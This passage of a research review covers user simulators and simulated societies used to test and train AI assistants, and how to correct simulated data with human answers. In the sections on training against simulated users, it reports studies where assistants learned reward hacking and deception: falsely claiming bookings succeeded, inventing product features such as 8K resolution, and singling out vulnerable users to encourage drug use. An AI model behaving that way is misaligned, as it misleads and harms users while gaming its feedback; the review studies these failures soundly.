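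Study participants can also be imperfect stand-ins for real customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. They attributed the difference to people's natural ambiguity and misunderstandings. But the participants were pursuing goals written by someone else, and a real customer is less likely to forget which item they want to return. The assistants in this study and in the one by Zhou and colleagues might therefore do better with real customers than with participants playing them.

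### Three ways of measuring realism

A simulator can write plausible messages but always play the same sort of person. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by comparing the variety of real and simulated users. The researchers took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a large collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT models, and gave 24 simulators the same goals as the real users. A language model described how each user made requests, gave feedback, provided background and so on. An algorithm then sorted these descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour, and the researchers compared the shares of real and simulated users in each group.

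The Jensen-Shannon divergence between real users and other real users with similar goals was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing, where 0 means no difference. The closest simulators were Gemini 3.1 Pro for coding (0.246) and UserLM-8b, a small model trained to imitate users, for writing (0.411). UserLM-8b had an advantage because its training data also came from WildChat. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro left out terse, businesslike users and produced too many effusively grateful ones.

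Mixing simulators narrowed the gap slightly. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation reduced the divergence to 0.226, still eight times the figure for real users. For writing, mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with UserLM-8b reduced it to 0.401. Mixing works when the models behave differently and one produces behavior the other lacks. A mixture of two similar models did worse than the better one alone.

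Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, instead tested whether simulated conversations lead to the same ratings of assistants as real ones. They collected 909 conversations in which people worked with nine assistants on a maths problem or a document, then had GPT-4o play the users and rate the assistants. Their results help separate the simulator's two jobs:

| Who wrote the user's messages (GPT-4o rated the assistant) | Correlation with human ratings: maths | Correlation with human ratings: documents |
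|---|---|---|
| The real person | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o with a basic prompt | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o with a profile of the person | 0.77 | 0.70 |

GPT-4o was a fairly good judge of average quality, and most of the problems came from the messages it wrote as the user. User profiles recovered about three-quarters of the loss in maths and less than half in document writing. The best profile for maths described only how the person interacted, such as the length of their messages and how often they asked for clarification. For documents, a full profile with preferences and writing style worked best.

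These profiles came from the same conversations that the simulator was trying to reproduce, which may be why they helped when the general instructions in Zhou and colleagues' test did not. A developer testing a new product has no such conversations. The correlations also compare averages for groups of conversations, which are easier to predict than one person's rating. In document writing, people rated all the assistants similarly except for two weak ones, so much of the agreement may come from recognising those two.

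In *ConvApparel*, Google researchers Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated users react realistically to a kind of assistant missing from the data used to build them. They collected 4,146 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with either a helpful assistant or a deliberately confusing one. They gave simulators only the conversations with the helpful assistant, as prompt examples or training data, and then tested them with the confusing one. Like real shoppers, these simulators showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations. A simulator given only written instructions stayed unnaturally patient. The test covered only one kind of bad assistant, but developers face a similar problem, because a new version of an assistant may behave in ways that no recorded user has encountered.

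A classifier trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones could detect every simulator, and gave the simulated conversations an average probability of 0.4% of being real. A much simpler program that used only words and pairs of words was 92% accurate. Differences in vocabulary may not change how an assistant performs, so a simulator that is easy to detect may still be useful for testing.

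Meshi and colleagues also asked shoppers how they had felt at each turn and compared a model's judgements with the answers. The model's satisfaction ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.165 with the shoppers' own. Ratings by human onlookers who read the conversations did no better, at 0.155, but their correlation with the model's ratings was 0.579. Researchers who validate a model judge against onlookers, as they usually do, will therefore overestimate how closely its ratings match what users felt.

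Simulators also rank differently depending on the measure. One small trained model, HumanLM-opinion, was nearly as close to real users as Gemini 3.1 Pro in Mehri and colleagues' coding test but scored only 46.9 on the User-Sim Index. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the weakest at imitating customers' behaviour on τ-bench. A good score on coding conversations is thus little reason to trust a simulator of airline customers, let alone patients.

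### Training against simulated users

A simulator's error affects a test only as far as the assistant's current behaviour brings it out, but training can change that behaviour and make the effect larger. Suppose 30% of real patients mention a crucial symptom only when asked, but simulated patients always mention it. The assistant asks about it in 80% of conversations and gives good advice whenever it knows about it. It will advise 94% of real patients well (70% + 0.8 × 30%) and 100% of simulated ones, so the test is 6 points too optimistic. If the developer then trains the assistant with the simulated patients, asking about the symptom won't improve its score and will make conversations longer, so it may stop asking. If it does, it will still advise 100% of simulated patients well but only 70% of real ones, and the error will grow from 6 points to 30.

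In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulator matters to real people. They trained copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance, even though its scores with the simulated user had improved in training. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%.

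An automated test gave more favourable results. On WildBench, a set of real user requests for which language models grade the answers with checklists, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 55.4% of comparisons with the original assistant, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4%. The test may favour the fine-tuned simulator, because WildBench's requests come from WildChat, the data that simulator was trained on. Starting from real opening messages and adding personas such as "impatient" raised the role-playing method's win rate to 61.3%. A larger role-playing model brought no clear further gain, while a larger fine-tuned simulator raised its assistant's win rate to 75.0%. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was greatest in creative writing and insignificant in maths and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the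 user.

These results support using human data to build simulators for training, but they don't show how much realism is enough. In Google's summary of its shopping study, Meshi and Goldman (2026) call this an open question.

Testing the assistant with an unfamiliar simulator can be an easy way to get early warning that it has adapted too closely to the one used in training. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned one coped well with role-playing models. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this problem "user-simulator hacking". When the simulated user's replies were nearly predictable, the assistant kept earning high training scores while its performance with other simulators got worse. Making the replies more random prevented this. But if every simulator volunteers the crucial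 symptom, testing with a second one will not reveal that the assistant has stopped asking about it.

### Training on simulated approval

A simulated user's judgements can also serve as the reward in training, which can then make behaviours that the simulator mistakenly favours more common. Many training methods multiply the odds of a behaviour by roughly exp(Δ/λ), where Δ is its advantage in reward and λ sets how strongly the method holds the assistant to its original behaviour. Suppose an assistant falsely claims to have completed a booking in 1% of conversations, and simulated users mistakenly score this 1 point higher than telling the truth. In a test, the mistake raises the average score by 0.01. With λ = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the false claim by about 148, so it appears in 60% of conversations and the mistake raises the average score by 0.6.

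Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the booking system failed, but the user could not see this and disliked hearing about errors. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

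In another setting, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and some gave a thumbs-up when the assistant encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users gave this feedback, the assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The harm would barely show in an average over all users, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect it.

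Williams and colleagues did no experiments with real users, because of the cost and the ethical problems. They wrote the vulnerable users' tendencies into the simulation, so the study shows only that training can find and exploit those tendencies if they exist, not how many real people would reward such advice. As evidence from people, they cite a separate study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who rated their answers. That study supports the finding about deception, but not the one about singling out vulnerable users.

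*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested its trained assistants with real people as well as simulated shoppers. The simulated shoppers asked an assistant about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Their benefit was scored as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. When the assistant was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, the shoppers' satisfaction rose but their actual benefit fell below zero. The assistant had learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it did not.

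To remedy this, they simulated what happened after the purchase and showed it to the simulated shopper before asking for a rating. The simulated outcome did not depend on what the assistant had said, so exaggerating could not improve it. This protects against exploitation even when the simulated outcomes contain mistakes, though an assistant could still learn to give bad advice if the outcomes were consistently wrong.

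The researchers then had 200 people shop with assistants trained in each way:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The main results therefore held with people. Both assistants pleased them equally at first, but one served them much better. People tested only the finished assistants, and the feedback used in training was still simulated. They also shopped for products that met requirements the researchers had set and read prewritten replies, so the study could not show what happens when a shopper asks a follow-up question or changes their mind.

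Other researchers are making simulated satisfaction more central to training. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulators that assess each reply from the user's point of view and supply the reward themselves. Assistants trained this way met more requirements on an automated checklist than assistants trained with a separate judge, and their training needed less computation. But Liang and colleagues' shoppers were satisfied at the end of the conversation as well. A rise in this kind of reward is therefore weak evidence that users are better off, unless someone also checks what happened to them afterwards.

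## Simulated societies and the formation of values

Unlike a simulated user, who deals with one assistant in one conversation, the agents in a simulated society influence one another over many rounds. Researchers can therefore ask how a value spreads from a few people to most people.

### From fixed rules to language models

In an agent-based model, many individual agents interact and produce patterns that nobody programmed directly. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, compare this to a flock of starlings, which moves like a single creature although each bird responds only to its neighbours. In a famous 1971 model by the economist Thomas Schelling, agents belong to two groups and move house when too few of their neighbours are from their own group. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours leads to sharply divided neighbourhoods.

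Rules like Schelling's are easy to inspect. A researcher can change how many similar neighbours an agent wants and run the model again to see the effect. But modellers often picked rules because they seemed sensible, without evidence that people follow them. Many social scientists also found the agents too simple, since they rarely had beliefs or memories and could not tell stories.

In a generative agent-based model, a language model replaces the rules that determine how agents behave. Each agent has a persona and usually a memory, reads what other agents have written, and writes a reply or makes a choice. Agents can therefore argue in ordinary language about topics such as the retirement age, but researchers can no longer state the rule an agent follows or trace why its position changed. The same agent may also behave differently when researchers rerun the simulation.

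Alignment researchers simulate value change partly to learn how norms spread among people who take advice from AI. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* cites an analysis in which about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, a small share of a huge total, asked for personal advice or help with decisions about other people. Cooperation depends partly on people's reputations, which an assistant could affect by telling users who behaved badly.

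Researchers also want to know what happens when people and AI systems learn from each other. Developers train assistants on people's preferences, the assistants influence those preferences, and developers train the next version on the changed preferences. Observing the long-term effects directly would take years, and any harm might be hard to undo by then.

### One outcome from several mechanisms

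Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users. Half think patients should make their own medical decisions, and half think patients should do what the doctor recommends. A year later, 80% think patients should decide.

This 80 to 20 split could have happened because 60% of the users who favoured doctors, or 300 people, changed their minds, making the split 800 to 200. It could also have happened without anybody changing their mind, if 75% of the users who favoured doctors stopped using the assistant, leaving 500 users on one side and 125 on the other. A combination of the two is also possible. If 20% of the users who favoured doctors changed their minds and 50% left, the split would be 600 to 150.

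The developer can't tell from the final percentages whether users changed their minds or left, but should respond differently in each case. If users changed their minds, the developer should find out whether the assistant persuaded them and, if so, whether it did so fairly. If users left, the developer should find out why, and should not treat the 80% as evidence of a new consensus. Retraining the assistant on the remaining users' preferences would probably make it even less attractive to those who left.

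A simulation of either process would match the final split perfectly, so the match would not show that the simulation used the right process. Larooij and Törnberg make the same point about agent-based models in general. Schelling's model shows that people's preferences could be enough to segregate a city, but racist lending and housing policies could produce the same pattern.

More detailed evidence can separate the explanations. In the example, the developer could count the users (1,000 if they were persuaded, 625 if they left) or follow individual accounts. The developer could also stop the assistant from giving opinions on the subject to a random half of users. If their views stop shifting, its opinions were probably the cause. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) similarly tests a proposed mechanism in a simulated society by measuring the effect of a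 matching intervention. It then checks whether the effect holds up with other models and wordings, and whether the agents' actions happened in the order the mechanism requires. This can establish what causes a pattern in the simulation, but only evidence from people can show that the same cause operates among them.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed study of people and AI learning from each other. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief or value becomes dominant and stays dominant while the alternatives die out. They hypothesize that an assistant learns people's beliefs, repeats them to people who trust it, and then learns the strengthened beliefs again, until the population is confident of something false. They examine this with a mathematical model, a simulation and real chat logs.

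In the mathematical model, one AI system and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each has a best estimate and a level of confidence in it (formally its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance). In every round:

1. Each person makes a new, noisy measurement and adds it to their private evidence.
2. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs, multiplying the confidence of each by λ₁, its trust in people.
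3. Each person combines their private evidence with the AI's belief, multiplying the AI's confidence by λ₂, their trust in the AI.

The error comes in the third step, when people treat the AI as an independent source even though its belief already includes what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns their updated beliefs, and everyone counts the same evidence again.

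One unit of a person's confidence becomes λ₁ units when it reaches the AI and λ₁λ₂ units when it comes back to each person. Across *N* − 1 people, that makes (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group settles on the truth if this number is at most 1, and that if

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

the probability of reaching the truth is zero. New measurements add the same amount of evidence every round, while the echo of old ones grows exponentially, so the group can never correct its early errors.

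With 100 people, the threshold is a trust of 0.1 in each direction. If both values are 0.11, each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by 1.21, and after 50 trips the group counts it about 14,000 times. If both are 0.09, each trip multiplies the weight by 0.81, and after 50 trips the repeated evidence adds almost nothing.

The apparent ease of lock-in depends on how the AI's trust in each person changes with the number of people. If the AI gave 100 people together only as much weight as one person, λ₁ would be 0.01 and the condition would become λ₂ > 1. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking and AI knowledge from other sources work against lock-in. The model also assumes a true answer that people keep measuring. This assumption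 suits factual questions, such as whether a drug works, better than questions of value, such as how much say patients should have.

#### The simulation

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The topics included population decline and the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinion and announced a summary. The agents repeatedly consulted the authority and revised their opinions. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

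On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg's legacy, they started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The simulation shows that a loop like this can remove disagreement even when nobody writes the updating rule by hand. But the people and the authority were all copies of one model, so their agreement may partly come from opinions or habits the copies shared.

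People may also revise their opinions differently from simulated agents. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a single revision. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after reading three comments from the same Reddit forum. Six models then simulated each person. When the models were given a person's initial view, five of them showed no significant overall bias, although their individual predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When the models had to generate the initial view from the person's demographics and personality, all six failed.

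The models changed their views more often than people did, but by less each time. Many people did not change their views at all after reading the comments. This difference is small in a single round, but in a long simulation each round starts from the simulated opinions of the one before. Even a simulation that starts with real opinions can therefore move away from anything people would believe, a risk Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift. Their models also leaned towards neutral answers, whereas the agents in the lock-in simulation went to extremes. The direction of the error may therefore depend on the setup, which makes it hard to correct for.

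#### The chat logs

For evidence from people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted more than five million concepts and arranged them in a hierarchy from broad to specific. They focused mainly on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Their main measure of diversity is based on the smallest branch of a concept tree that contains two concepts drawn at random from people's messages. The score is logarithmic and runs from 0, if all the concepts are identical, to 1, if typical pairs share only the trunk. In a tree of a million concepts, a set whose pairs all meet in branches of a thousand concepts would score 0.5.

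Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. One possible reason is that people used the two models for different kinds of work, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference on moral and political subjects.

The second question was whether the trend turned downwards when a new model version replaced the old one. Most other influences on what people write change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of an update is harder to attribute to them. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three updates with enough data. The result for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update was less certain, because only one of the five other diversity measures showed a significant drop there and one pointed upwards.

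They also followed the most active 1% of users individually. After updates, these users' messages became less diverse on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure was not one of them (*p* = 0.07).

Unlike the simulation, the logs contain the words of real people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. Analyzing individual users also helps distinguish between possible causes of a fall in the diversity of messages. Overall diversity may fall simply because users with unusual interests left, but their departure cannot make the messages of any one remaining user less diverse.

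Other explanations are possible. A new version may be better at certain tasks, so people use it more for those tasks and their messages become less varied, even though their beliefs stay the same. Some other event at about the same time as an update may have changed what people wrote. People also don't tell a chatbot everything they believe, and someone who stops asking it about abortion may hold the same view as before. The logs also don't show the other half of the loop, in which the new version learns from its users. OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations, and any change to a model could affect what people write to it.

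Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They suggest randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some users. This would test whether the replies narrow people's ideas. To test the whole loop, a developer would also have to train new versions of the chatbot on feedback from those users.

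### Stable agents in a distorted population

The agents in the lock-in simulation changed too readily, but agents that hold steady can also misrepresent a population, as Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) found in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*. They built about 1,200 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona had a high, medium or low position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival and security to concern with self-expression.

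The personas argued in pairs about subjects such as unemployment benefits and AI in recruitment. Each had about six conversations and kept a written memory of them. Another language model judged which values each persona had expressed. The table uses the stricter of two methods for scoring faithfulness and drift.

| | Assigned | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed the assigned values in the first two conversations | – | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
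| Drifted from those first two conversations | – | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Moderate on both scales | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| Traditional and focused on survival | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |

With GPT-4o, individual drift was rare, yet a third of the moderates disappeared. Both results hold because they are measured from different starting points. Drift is the change since a persona's first two conversations, while the distortion is the difference between the final values and those the researchers assigned. A persona can therefore differ from its assigned values from the start and still show no drift.

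The share of moderates fell by 6.8 percentage points, but only 1.9% of all personas drifted. Even if all of those had begun as moderates, drift would account for less than a third of the loss, so most of the missing moderates had never sounded moderate. A researcher who measured only drift would conclude that the simulation preserved people's values, even though more than half of the personas had failed to express them from the start.

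The failure was more common among personas with a persuasive conversational style, whose odds of failing were about five times as high with GPT-4o. Atif and colleagues suspect that a model told to persuade uses generally effective arguments instead of those that fit the persona. In a smaller test with 82 personas, removing the demographic details and leaving only the values raised GPT-4o's faithfulness to 71%. The two tests are not fully comparable, because the smaller one covered all combinations of values evenly, but the result suggests that a model may follow a stereotype of, say, an older rural worker instead of the values in that worker's profile.

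These percentages are approximate, because the judge's agreement with two human annotators on 40 conversations was only moderate (0.41, where 1 is perfect). The real respondents also never had these arguments, and moderate people may sound less moderate when they have to defend a position, so some of the distortion may come from the task. Still, a developer who used such a society to study polarisation would start with too few moderates, before any agent had influenced another.

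### Whether conventions emerge or come from training data

Training leakage is a particular problem for simulated societies, because a language model's training data may describe the pattern that researchers hope to see emerge. The clearest dispute concerns the naming game, in which agents meet in random pairs and each picks a name from a list. In one version, both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that whole populations of language-model agents came to use the same name, although each agent had access only to the results of its own past rounds.

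Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may have been reproducing material about such games from their training data. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice after a success, and many predicted that everyone would settle on one option. If models can already produce these answers, researchers could not tell from a population's behaviour alone whether it had invented a convention or reproduced a familiar result.

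*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), by the original researchers, reports that when models were asked how many others were playing, every response described a game between two players. The advice to repeat a success works with a single partner but not in a population. If one pair settles on F, another settles on J, and all four agents stick to their choice, the population never agrees. The agents must therefore have adjusted to the partners they met. Small groups of agents that always used a different name could also overturn an established convention, which should not happen if the others were following a script that told them to keep it.

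This is a good answer to the claim that the models only recited a known result, but it leaves open whether they reached agreement in the way people do. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this with 12 open models. At first, conventions seemed to form without negotiation, because the agents preferred the same names on the list. When each agent was given the list in a different random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took one and a half to two and a half times as long, and the eighth no longer reached it reliably. So the agents could negotiate, but much of their original speed came from copies of one model making the same first choice.

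Another test for recall is to change the rules so that the familiar behaviour no longer benefits the player. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing. Bin Tareaf instead gave the second player 40 points for rejecting, which makes refusal the better choice for any offer below 40. The only model trained to reason was also the only one to set its threshold at 40. Memory does not explain all of the failures, since three models had no clear threshold under either set of rules.

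In a game where players contribute to a common fund, eight of 11 models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none matched them at the end. A simulation that matches people only at the start is of little use for studying how their values change. The models were fairly small and ran on one consumer graphics card, so stronger ones may do better.

### How researchers validate simulated societies

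Few studies make comparisons as demanding as these. In Larooij and Törnberg's review, mentioned earlier, 22 of 35 papers relied mainly on subjective validation, and 15 used nothing else. Raters found the agents believable, or the researchers noticed a resemblance to some well-known social pattern. Some researchers asked a language model whether the behaviour looked realistic. Only one person classified the papers, but it is fairly easy to tell a comparison with data from a judgement of plausibility.

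Objective comparisons can also measure the wrong thing. To learn how a social network's ranking of posts affects what people share, researchers need to compare what people and agents share. Showing that simulated posts read like real ones helps little. Even the narrower test of imitating posts can give very different results from one language to another. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, trained a small model on the replies of active users of X (formerly Twitter) and compared its replies with the users' own. The correlation in sentiment was 0.59 in English but only 0.25 in German.

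#### Why the average is not enough

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that language models tend to act as an "average persona", which reduces the differences between agents. Simulated surveys show the same variance compression, but in a simulated society it can change the outcome completely.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model shows how a simulator can represent the average person correctly and still be wrong about whether a norm spreads. Suppose 100 people will each adopt a new norm, such as labelling AI-written messages, once enough others have done so. One person needs nobody else to start, the next needs one other person, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 adopt the norm. The average threshold is 49.5. If a simulator gives everyone that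 threshold, nobody starts, so it predicts 0% adoption instead of 100%.

Wu and colleagues examined 21 influential papers on simulations with language models. Fourteen compared the simulation with human evidence. All fourteen checked averages, but only nine checked how much the agents varied, and most of those nine found less variation than among people. Nine of the 21 papers studied questions that depend heavily on variation, such as when opinions tip from one side to the other, and only four of these checked both the average and the variation.

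Some questions can be studied without diverse agents. Schelling's model produces divided neighbourhoods even when all agents have the same preference, and language models have reproduced human cooperation at the group level while failing to match individual players. But researchers can't assume that this is true of questions about values, because new moral views often begin with a few unusual people, whom an average persona leaves out.

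#### From known experiments to new predictions

A more ambitious approach is to validate the agents on known experiments and then use them to predict the results of new ones. Cross, Haber and Yamins tried this with GPT-4o in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*. They started with a simple agent and added components only when it failed to behave as people had.

The researchers first tried to reproduce a 2016 experiment in which people could pay to punish a stranger for being selfish towards someone else. Others then trusted the punishers more, and the punishers were in fact more trustworthy. The simplest simulated agents punished every time. Giving agents different personas produced some variety, but other agents still did not trust punishers more. Agents trusted punishers more, sending them 22% more money, only when the researchers also prompted each agent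 to think about what its partner was thinking.

The second target was a 2014 experiment on gossip and exclusion in groups that contributed to a common fund. The agents from the first study reproduced three of its six main effects. One effect they missed was the decline in people's contributions over time when there was no way to punish free-riders. Adding a prompt to think strategically about earnings raised the total to five, but a prompt to reflect on emotions did not help.

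In the second stage, Cross and colleagues simulated conditions that the original researchers had not studied. When punishment was secret, the share of agents who punished fell from 64.8% to 48.9%. When groups could talk before each round, average contributions rose from 35.8 to 38.2 points. Cross and colleagues take the first result as a sign that people punish partly for their reputation and partly because they care about fairness.

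This procedure is better than asking whether agents look believable, because it produces predictions that could be wrong. But nobody has yet tested these predictions on people, and success in the first stage is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers kept adding components until the agents matched known results, and GPT-4o's training data probably included descriptions of both experiments. Different prompts might fit the old results equally well but predict something else about secret punishment. Until there are human data, the 48.9% describes only GPT-4o with certain prompts, and gives little reason to think that people have the same motives.

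### Values that form over years

Nobody has yet compared a simulated society with a record of how particular people's values formed over years. Pohl and colleagues measured changes of opinion within one session. The logs that Qiu and colleagues used cover a year, but they record what people wrote to a chatbot, not what those people valued. Atif and colleagues say they don't claim to reproduce how human values evolve.

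Running a simulation for longer doesn't easily close the gap between how agents and people form values. When an agent "remembers" its past, its prompt contains a longer summary, but the underlying language model stays the same. People's values develop as they grow up, raise children, lose jobs, change friends and live with the results of earlier choices. A simulation can include a sentence about losing a job, but researchers don't know whether that sentence changes an agent the way losing a job changes a person.

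To test such a simulation properly, researchers would need to follow the same people for several years and record their values, major life events and AI use. They would build the simulation from the first round of answers, then use it unchanged to predict each person's later answers. Psychologists have already tracked young adults' values over eight years and teenagers' over four, so part of the method exists. The simulation would have to predict better than assuming that nobody's values change, which is hard to beat because adults' values are fairly stable. Researchers would also need to keep track of who dropped out, or they could again mistake a change in who answered for a change in people's values.

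## Correcting simulated data with human data

Developers can usually question some people, but rarely as many as they would like. Statistical correction uses their answers to estimate a simulator's error and remove it from a particular estimate. The corrected estimate can be more precise than one based on the human answers alone, and it is correct on average even when the simulator is badly wrong.

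### Why accuracy is not enough

Even an accurate simulator may need correction, because its errors can distort the difference between groups. In the medical example, 80% of older users and 60% of younger users prefer the cautious reply. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts the choices of 90% of users in each group. If it errs only by predicting the direct reply for older users who prefer the cautious one, and the cautious reply for younger users who prefer the direct one, it puts both groups at 70% and the 20-point gap disappears. If the errors run the other way in both groups, the gap doubles to 40 points, although accuracy is still 90%.

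In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) used a computer simulation to test a regression on labels that were right 90% of the time. A researcher might run such a regression to find out how an opinion varies with age. The estimate was off by roughly 30%, according to Hullman and colleagues, and the coverage of the 95% confidence intervals, meaning how often they contained the true value, was only about 40% instead of 95%. The paper is about models that label documents, but the arithmetic is the same when a model predicts people's answers.

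### Two conditions for using simulated answers directly

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) derives two conditions under which researchers can use a model's output as it is. The paper makes no assumptions about how the model works, since developers often keep those details secret.

The condition they call "no training leakage" concerns how researchers measure accuracy. The cases they test the model on must not flatter it by overlapping with its training data more than other cases do. For each case *r*, let *D*ᵣ be 1 if the researcher picked it for the test and 0 otherwise, and let *L*ᵣ be the size of the model's error. Let *q*ᵣ be the probability of the case's actual training status (in the training data or not), and *q*ᵣ′ the same probability given that the researcher picked it. The condition is

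E[Σ *D*ᵣ × (*q*ᵣ′/*q*ᵣ − 1) × *L*ᵣ] = 0

If researchers choose cases independently of the training data, every ratio is 1 and the sum is zero. They can achieve this by testing a random sample from a complete list of the cases they care about, or by using questions written after the model's release, provided the model is fixed and published.

Telling a model to ignore what it has learned does not work. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of descriptions from a sample of 10,000 US congressional bills and asked it to complete them. It reproduced 344 word for word. When they told it to use no information from after the bill's introduction, it still reproduced 330.

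The other condition concerns the quantity that researchers want to estimate. Statisticians usually define such a quantity, θ, as the value that makes the average of some expression *g* equal to zero. For a mean, *g* is *Y* − θ, where *Y* is a person's answer. If *Ŷ* is the simulated answer and *X* is what the researcher knows about the person, the condition is

E[*g*(*Ŷ*, *X*; θ)] = E[*g*(*Y*, *X*; θ)] for every θ

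For a mean, this requires the simulator's errors to average zero. For a gap between two groups, it requires the errors to have the same average in both. In the medical example, which has equal numbers of older and younger users, the errors were −10 points for older users and +10 for younger ones. These errors average zero, so the overall share stays at 70%, but they differ between the groups, so the simulated gap is wrong.

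Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model can safely replace human measurements for every possible question only if it reproduces them exactly in every case. Knowing that its errors are small is not enough, because small errors can still correlate with age, income or whatever else the researcher is studying. Hullman and colleagues conclude that a researcher who could confirm an exact match would already know enough about people's answers to do without the model.

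### Why more simulated respondents do not help

If a simulator is off by *b* and each simulated answer has variance σ², the expected squared error of the average of *M* answers is

σ²/*M* + *b*²

Increasing *M* shrinks only the first term, so in Hou and Wang's example of a simulator that is 5 points off, coverage falls from 81.4% with 100 simulated respondents to 10.9% with 1,000. The standard error shrinks from 5 points, the same as the bias, to 1.6 points, less than a third of the bias. With 10,000 respondents, coverage would be practically zero.

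A random sample of 1,000 real people would give an equally narrow interval, but around the true share. Simulated respondents cost so little that a developer can easily generate enough of them to produce a narrow interval that excludes the true share.

### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of its users would like an assistant to give its opinion on moral questions when asked. The developer has a profile of each user, picks 100 users at random and asks them. A simulator then predicts, from the profiles alone, how likely each of them is to say yes. It does the same for 900 other randomly chosen users whom the developer does not ask.

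Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two sets:

estimate = average prediction for the 900 + average of (answer − prediction) for the 100

Suppose the average prediction is 58% for the 900 and 55% for the 100, and 46 of the 100 say yes. The simulator was 9 points too high for the people whose answers are known, so the estimate is 58 − 9 = 49%.

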